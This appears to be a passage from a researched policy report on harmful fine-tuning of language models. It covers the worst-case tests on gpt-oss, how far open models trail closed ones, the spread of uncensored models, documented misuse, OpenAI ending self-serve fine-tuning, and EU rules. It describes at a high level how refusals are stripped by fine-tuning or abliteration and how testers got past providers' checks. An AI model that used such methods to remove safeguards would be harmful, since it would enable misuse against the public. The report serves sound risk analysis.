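OpenAI's failure to reach High by fine-tuning is stronger evidence than most failed attacks, which are usually weak evidence, because its researchers used the company's own training software and far more computing power than an ordinary attacker has. A hobbyist with a rented GPU is therefore unlikely to reach High.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. Correcting this bias would strengthen the conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk, but other limitations weaken it. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and the cybersecurity data included no real undiscovered software flaws. Attackers can also keep improving their tools for years after a release.

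Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release only with existing models can let small increases in risk add up. If every new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, no single release looks important, but ten releases raise the score by 30 points. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

The developer also chooses the tests, the imagined attacker and the limit, and it usually wants to release the model. SecureBio's involvement helped reduce this conflict of interest in the biology tests, but the cybersecurity tests had no equivalent outside partner.

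OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After similar training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology. O'Brien and colleagues got strong protection by filtering out documents related to biological threats, so OpenAI may have removed too little data to protect gpt-oss.

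### How close open models are to closed ones

The gpt-oss results are more than a year old, and open models have improved a great deal since. Outsiders have done much of the public testing of the newer models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

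Several groups have estimated how many months open models lag behind closed ones, usually by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. The UK's AISI measured the gap for cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI estimated it for general ability and later for cybersecurity, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures for general ability.

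| Estimate | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

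AISI had earlier measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed on AISI's tests. Barry's figure is slightly larger, but the two analyses use different tests, so the difference doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

Open models can now do some of what gpt-oss could not. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An attack needed only one click from the victim. This was a controlled test and provides no evidence that criminals have done the same. But it means that OpenAI's reassuring cybersecurity result for gpt-oss can't be applied to the open models of late 2026.

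### Models with their refusals removed

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for releases between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had intentionally removed safety behavior by fine-tuning, abliteration or related methods. Other users had compressed and reposted these models 8,164 times, often in formats that run on a home computer. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the size used in most of the attack experiments, made up 41% of all entries.

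The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a free tool that automated the removal of refusals appeared in late 2025. Before then, making one required some knowledge of how language models work internally.

Reposting makes the models hard to withdraw. Hugging Face no longer carries the 936 copies that one account had posted, but 10a Labs reports that other copies remain elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of the reposts, so the supply depends largely on a few people.

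These figures count postings, and the same set of weights can be posted many times. A language model sorted the search results in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not have people check its accuracy. The figures are a good indication of scale but not an exact count.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models on Hugging Face derive from one another and from training datasets, and identified 11,598 "uncensored" models. All 84 models in a random sample of these were indeed uncensored. Twenty-five of the 11,598 had each been downloaded more than a million times, and the most popular had been downloaded more than 19 million times.

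That most popular model, however, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that never had safety mechanisms. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks safeguards, whether or not someone removed them, so their total overstates the results of harmful fine-tuning. A download also doesn't show what the person wanted, since researchers, novelists and computer-security professionals all have lawful reasons to use a model that doesn't refuse.

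### Evidence of harm

The existence of thousands of unrestricted models doesn't establish how much damage they do. The next best evidence is what people build with them.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve either lawful or harmful ends. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. They averaged seven each, so many probably have few users.

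Lin and colleagues found 52 web services running on uncensored models and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. The services offered sexual role-play, help with hacking and malicious code, among other things. Some of the sexual material involved children. This is the clearest documented misuse in either study, because producing such material is itself harmful. The harm from hacking tools depends on how people use them, and forum listings and GitHub projects don't show how many people the tools have hurt.

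The evidence on large-scale cyberattacks is more disputed. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability at which some safety advocates had predicted disaster, but that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He revisited this argument a few weeks later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), pointing out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use a flaw in Firefox, for instance, the attacker must also get people to visit a malicious website.

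Reports of critical software flaws surged after Lambert first made the argument. On October 30, 2026, he wrote that he largely stood by it but was nervous about it. A month is a short time to judge, and successful attackers rarely announce which model they used. But even if investigators traced an attack to an open model, harmful fine-tuning might have contributed little. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity challenges in OpenAI's tests, so an attacker may be able to do much of this work with an unmodified model.

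### OpenAI's withdrawal and what other companies offer

OpenAI is ending fine-tuning for its hosted models in stages, which its *Deprecations* page sets out:

| Date | Who loses the ability to start new training jobs |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

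Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI shuts down the model it was built on. A customer wrote in the OpenAI forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the service offered only GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026, more than two months before fine-tuning ends.

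OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. Its emphasis had changed since 2025, when it recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option". Some customers suspected other motives. One guessed in another forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, that OpenAI wanted to save money.

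The reasons in the email concern cost and demand, not safety, so the withdrawal shouldn't count as evidence that OpenAI considers fine-tuning too dangerous to sell.

Other companies did not withdraw fine-tuning at the same time. Sawers reports that in May 2026, business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI's dates apply to its own platform, and Microsoft has offered fine-tuning of OpenAI models on Azure under its own terms. Thinking Machines opened its hosted service for training open-weight models in October 2025. Its customers could already download and train those models elsewhere, so the service adds convenience and computing power more than access.

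### Whether to offer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning helps customers most when they can't get what they need from a model by prompting. In the SafeMERGE trials, for example, fine-tuning made Llama 2 much more accurate on biomedical questions. Newer models already know more, which supports OpenAI's argument that demand is falling. But demand has not disappeared, and Sawers cites Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who says that a few AI companies now train models more than ever, often by continuous reinforcement learning on their own products.

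Researchers also benefit when developers offer fine-tuning. Much of what outsiders know about how closed models respond to harmful training comes from tests by people who could buy access to fine-tuning. If only the developer can run such tests, the public has to rely on the developer's account of them.

A company that doesn't let others fine-tune its best model can also limit competition by keeping the most valuable specialized products for itself or for partners it selects.

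The most common reply to safety concerns is that people can fine-tune open models anyway. Closing a hosted fine-tuning service might even make things worse, since some customers would switch to open models, and nobody would screen their data or monitor the finished model. Open models are also useful for defense. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to help fight off a cyberattack.

The case against offering fine-tuning is that attackers may be able to turn each tunable model into an unrestricted model of equal ability. The attacks are cheap and usually preserve most of the model's capability, and outside testers have repeatedly got past providers' checks. The availability of open models answers this concern only for capabilities that those models already have. By the estimates above, the best closed models are three to seven months ahead, so fine-tuning access to a new flagship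 could give an attacker capabilities that no downloadable model has.

How much that matters depends partly on how well the provider monitors the finished model, which outsiders have not been able to measure. If monitoring catches most serious misuse, a few months' lead in ability adds a modest amount of risk.

#### Middle courses

A provider could offer fine-tuning only for weaker models, letting customers train a closed model once an open-weight model matches it. An attacker gains little from access to a model that is no better than a free download, but customers with the hardest tasks have to wait. In November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let customers tune only older or smaller models, though not necessarily for this reason. The provider also needs to compare the models on dangerous abilities specifically, because two models with the same overall score may differ in biology or hacking.

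A developer can also limit fine-tuning to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2024. Vetting makes deliberate misuse harder but does not prevent accidental harm, since an honest company's data can also weaken a model's refusals. It tends to exclude students and small firms, and it could exclude independent researchers, who would need the provider's approval to study fine-tuning attacks on its models.

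The third course is to judge a model by what its unrestricted version can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This fits the evidence on defenses best, because it doesn't rely on refusals surviving fine-tuning. A hosted provider could use the same test to decide which models customers may train. If the unrestricted version is not very dangerous, harmful training that gets past screening does limited damage. But the approach only helps if the developer sets the limit in advance and is willing to hold back a model that exceeds it. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. Retests of such defenses suggest developers can't count on having those methods in time.

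Sites that host models also have some influence. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face removes uncensored models only after users report them. 10a Labs observes that acting against the few accounts that make most of the reposts would affect availability more than acting against the many original makers. Acting against the reposters would also affect lawful users, and new accounts could take over the reposting.

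### European rules for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they describe how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

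Harmful fine-tuning falls far below that level. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations, and a third of that is about $3 \times 10^{22}$. The attack that Qi and colleagues used to recover most of the knowledge TAR had blocked took roughly $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, about 37,000 times fewer.

The threshold exempts a small company that adapts a model for its own customers from obligations meant for large developers. It also exempts someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result, although other laws still apply to what people do with that model. Under the Act, the duty to assess what an altered model could do therefore falls mainly on the original developer, before release.
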